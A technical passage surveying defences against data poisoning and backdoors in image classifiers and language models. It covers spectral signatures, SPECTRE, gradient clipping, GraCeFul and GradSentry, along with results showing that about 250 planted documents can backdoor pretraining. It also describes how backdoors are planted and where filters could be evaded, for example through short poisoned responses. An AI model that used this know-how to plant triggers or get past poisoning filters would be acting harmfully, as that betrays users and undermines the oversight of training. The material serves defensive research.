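The filter missed the most images where the attack was weakest, which fits the idea that a backdoor becomes visible because the network learns it. The signal was too weak to detect in raw pixels, and the lengths of the activation vectors didn't separate poisoned images from clean ones well either.

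The deletion inequality also applies to activations, and it was nearly exact in one experiment that planted images of planes among images of birds. The largest singular value was 1,194 for the birds alone and 1,613 with the planes included. Planes made up 500 of the 5,500 images, so by the inequality they could shift the mean by at most (1,613/√5,500)·√0.1 = 6.9. The actual shift was 6.2. The gap between birds and planes therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variance along the top direction.

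Tran and colleagues also prove that the test separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ is the spread within each group. In this experiment, that condition would require a distance of about 137, but the method worked at the actual distance of 68.

The method needs enough planted images, though. With fewer than about 200 planes at the same distance of 68, the largest singular value would probably reflect ordinary differences between birds. The method still worked when cats and dogs were combined into a single class of "pets", which increases the variation among the clean images. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 0.3% of the time.

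### Making a weak signature visible

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021) handles weak signals by first rescaling the activations so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean activations have variance 100 along one direction and 1 along the others, and 1% of the examples are planted 7 units away along one of the low-variance directions. The planted examples add about 0.5 to the variance there, so the direction with variance 100 is still the top one. After rescaling, the planted direction has a variance of 1.5 and every other direction has a variance of about 1, so the planted direction becomes the top one.

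The rescaling needs a robust estimate of the clean covariance. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance would make the variance 1 in every direction, including the one with the planted group, so the signal would disappear.

SPECTRE then uses the quantum entropy score of Dong and colleagues, which combines many directions instead of only the top one. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses the limiting case in which the score becomes the squared component along the top direction of the rescaled activations. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever one of their benchmark attacks succeeded, even where earlier methods could not find the planted examples.

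Both methods can fail when the planted examples have ordinary activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on planted images that did not show the trigger. The filter was given the correct class to check and flagged 135 images, more than the 100 that were planted. It found none of the planted images for most pairs of classes and almost half in the best case. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15.

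*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a backdoor attack on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. SPECTRE could not separate the planted examples from the clean ones on CIFAR-10, and the paper concludes that SPECTRE is not a reliable defence against this attack.

Spectral signatures are still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) revisits them for models of program code. Every attack in its experiments succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model.

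### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A defence can also limit the effect of planted examples without identifying them. Hong and colleagues used a training method from differential privacy that clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise. They kept the noise low enough to preserve accuracy where possible, even if that left no meaningful privacy guarantee.

Clipping worked best against a single planted example. In this attack, the adversary adds one normal-looking, correctly labelled example to make the model misclassify one chosen test input. On shopping records, clipping cut the attack's success rate against a linear classifier from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half of its accuracy. Adding noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss of accuracy.

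With several planted examples, the attack on the linear classifier succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping level. Clipping only raised the average number of examples the attacker needed, from 1.1 to 5.4. Clipped gradients that point the same way still add up, as they do under any length cap. Adding enough noise brought the success rate down to 7%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy by three-quarters.

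Clipping also failed against an attack by Steinhardt and colleagues designed to lower overall accuracy. The attacker planted 4,320 examples among 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats. The classifier lost 18% of its accuracy without a defence and 22% with tight clipping. The planted examples had only three distinct values, and 3,970 of them were identical coats. A spectral test can detect such repetition, but clipping doesn't because it only limits the length of each gradient.

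### Clustering gradients before training

The spectral signatures method examines each class separately, so it is also difficult to apply to language models, whose free-form answers have no class labels. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) returns to per-example gradients. It computes them before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. At that stage, the model has not yet learned the backdoor, so the gradients of the planted examples have not shrunk.

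GraCeFul uses only the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, this gradient has about 131 million entries for each example. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which is also used to compress images, and keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the entries. It then reduces each example to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

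Wu and colleagues tested it on four sets of questions and answers with three kinds of trigger, poisoning 10% of the examples. The planted answers ended with an invitation to click a malicious link. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 82% to 99% of the time. After filtering, the success rate was 0% in all 12 cases, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. These success rates are lower bounds, because an attack counted only if the whole response matched the planted one, so a different answer that still included the link would not have counted.

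How well the filtering works depends on which layer the gradients come from. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first attention layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time after filtering. Gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as those from the output layer.

Discarding the smaller cluster is safe only if the data contains poisoned examples and they are the minority. On clean data, GraCeFul still forms two clusters and discards one.

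### Scoring the spectrum of a single example

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid clustering by scoring each example separately. They also use the gradient of the output layer before fine-tuning. For one example, this gradient is a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each component of the model's internal state. GradSentry keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, then computes the 16 largest singular values s₁, …, s₁₆. With pⱼ = sⱼ/(s₁ + … + s₁₆), the score is the normalised entropy

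H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)/log 16.

H is close to 0 if one singular value is much larger than the rest and equals 1 if all 16 are the same. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples usually have high scores. GradSentry removes every example that scores above the gap between the low and high scores in the data set, or above 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

GradSentry's matrix comes from a single example and contains no information about the others, unlike the gradient matrix G in the deletion inequality, which has one row per example. The score also ignores magnitude. Multiplying an example's gradient by 1,000 makes its pull 1,000 times stronger but leaves H unchanged. A low score therefore does not bound an example's influence, and the evidence for GradSentry is entirely experimental.

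Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with the same four data sets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. In all 16 settings, it found every poisoned example and reduced the measured attack success to 0%. The table compares it with GraCeFul and with CUBE, an earlier method that clusters internal activations. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter finds with the share of removed examples that are poisoned.

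| | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples found, WebQA | 100% | 89% to 90% | 100% |
| F1, WebQA | 49% to 53% | 94% to 95% | 70% to 73% |
| F1, other three data sets | 31% to 71% | 99% to 100% | 97% to 100% |
| Clean examples kept when nothing is poisoned, WebQA | 79% | 52% | 89% |
| Clean examples kept when nothing is poisoned, average | 73% | 79% | 97% |

On WebQA, a set of 3,401 questions from web searches, GradSentry's F1 of about 70% means that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean. The set had 340 poisoned examples, so GradSentry removed roughly 250 to 300 clean ones, or 8% to 10% of the clean data. Removing them had little effect on accuracy, which was 40% to 43% with GradSentry and 39% to 43% without any defence. GraCeFul removed far fewer clean examples but missed about 35 to 40 poisoned ones, too few to produce a measurable backdoor.

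GradSentry also found all the poisoned examples when they made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data, while clustering methods failed when most of the data was poisoned. But using the output layer is again important. With the automatic threshold, GradSentry's F1 was only 18% for many middle layers. A filter would get the same score by flagging the entire data set when a tenth of it is poisoned.

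### What an attacker could change

Zhao and colleagues tested one attack designed to defeat GradSentry. The attacker adds ordinary sentences to the question and puts the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious text, so that the gradient looks more like a clean example's. GradSentry still found every poisoned example. Zhao and colleagues note that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisoned text with low entropy, but leave that attack for future work.

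The attacks they did test varied the trigger much more than the response. All 16 settings used the same invitation to click a link, and the adaptive attack kept it too. A formula in the paper suggests that this matters. The gradient of the output layer is

Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ,

where, for each token t, pₜ is the vector of predicted probabilities, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere, and hₜ is the model's internal state. Each token contributes a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, so the gradient of an example with T tokens has at most T.

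If training computes the loss only on the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the length of the answer limits the score. A three-token answer can score at most log 3/log 16 = 0.40, and an eight-token answer at most 0.75. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on the FreebaseQA data set, the best thresholds were about 0.755 to 0.758. Poisoned examples may therefore have scored highly partly because the link made their answers longer.

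Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that poisoned examples spread the gradient over more directions because they have to preserve normal behaviour and teach the trigger at the same time. One could tell the two explanations apart by testing a backdoor with a short response, such as a wrong name or a single "yes". If length is the main cause, GradSentry would miss the backdoor.

### How few documents are enough

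In the fine-tuning experiments, a tenth of the data was usually poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied much smaller shares in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

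The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In other tests, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows, and more complex behaviour may require more poisoned documents.

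The table applies the deletion inequality to 250 documents, assuming all training documents are the same length. The last column gives the component each planted gradient would need along a shared direction to add a variance of σ², the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction.

| Model | Share of tokens planted | Limit on the shift in the mean gradient | Component needed to add σ² |
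|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 0.006σ | 170σ |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 0.0013σ | 790σ |

The inequality therefore limits these documents to almost no effect on the mean gradient, and the limit shrinks as the clean data grows. But the backdoor was equally strong in both models, so a small limit on the mean gradient doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The classifier from the start of this section shows how this can happen. Suppose training uses one example at a time with a step size of 0.1. Clean examples have no gradient along b, so only the planted ones change it. After 250 planted examples, b has risen from 0 to about 3.1, and the model gives the target label a probability of 96% when the trigger is present. The result is the same with a thousand clean examples or a billion. Souly and colleagues similarly suggest that a model needs a certain number of training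 steps on poisoned data. In real networks, clean data does have some effect, since further training on it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

The last column of the table shows why a spectral filter could miss the documents even if it examined them before the model had learned the backdoor. For planted gradients of ordinary length to have a component of 790σ, the gradients' total variance would have to be at least about 620,000σ². That is possible with 13 billion parameters, but only if the variance is spread over very many directions. If a few directions dominate, the planted gradients would have to be unusually long, and a simple check on length could find them.

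A per-example score doesn't weaken as poisoned examples become rarer. On its best data sets, GradSentry discarded only 0.06% of clean examples. At that rate, a filter would remove about 93,000 of the 155 million documents in the largest run, a small loss if it catches the 250 planted ones. But GradSentry needs a trained model to compute its gradients, and Zhao and colleagues have tested it only on fine-tuning data. Pretraining documents are also much longer than the answers in those tests. The gradient of a clean document with 1,680 tokens, the average length of the planted ones, can have far more than 16 nonzero singular values, so the document may score as highly as a poisoned one.
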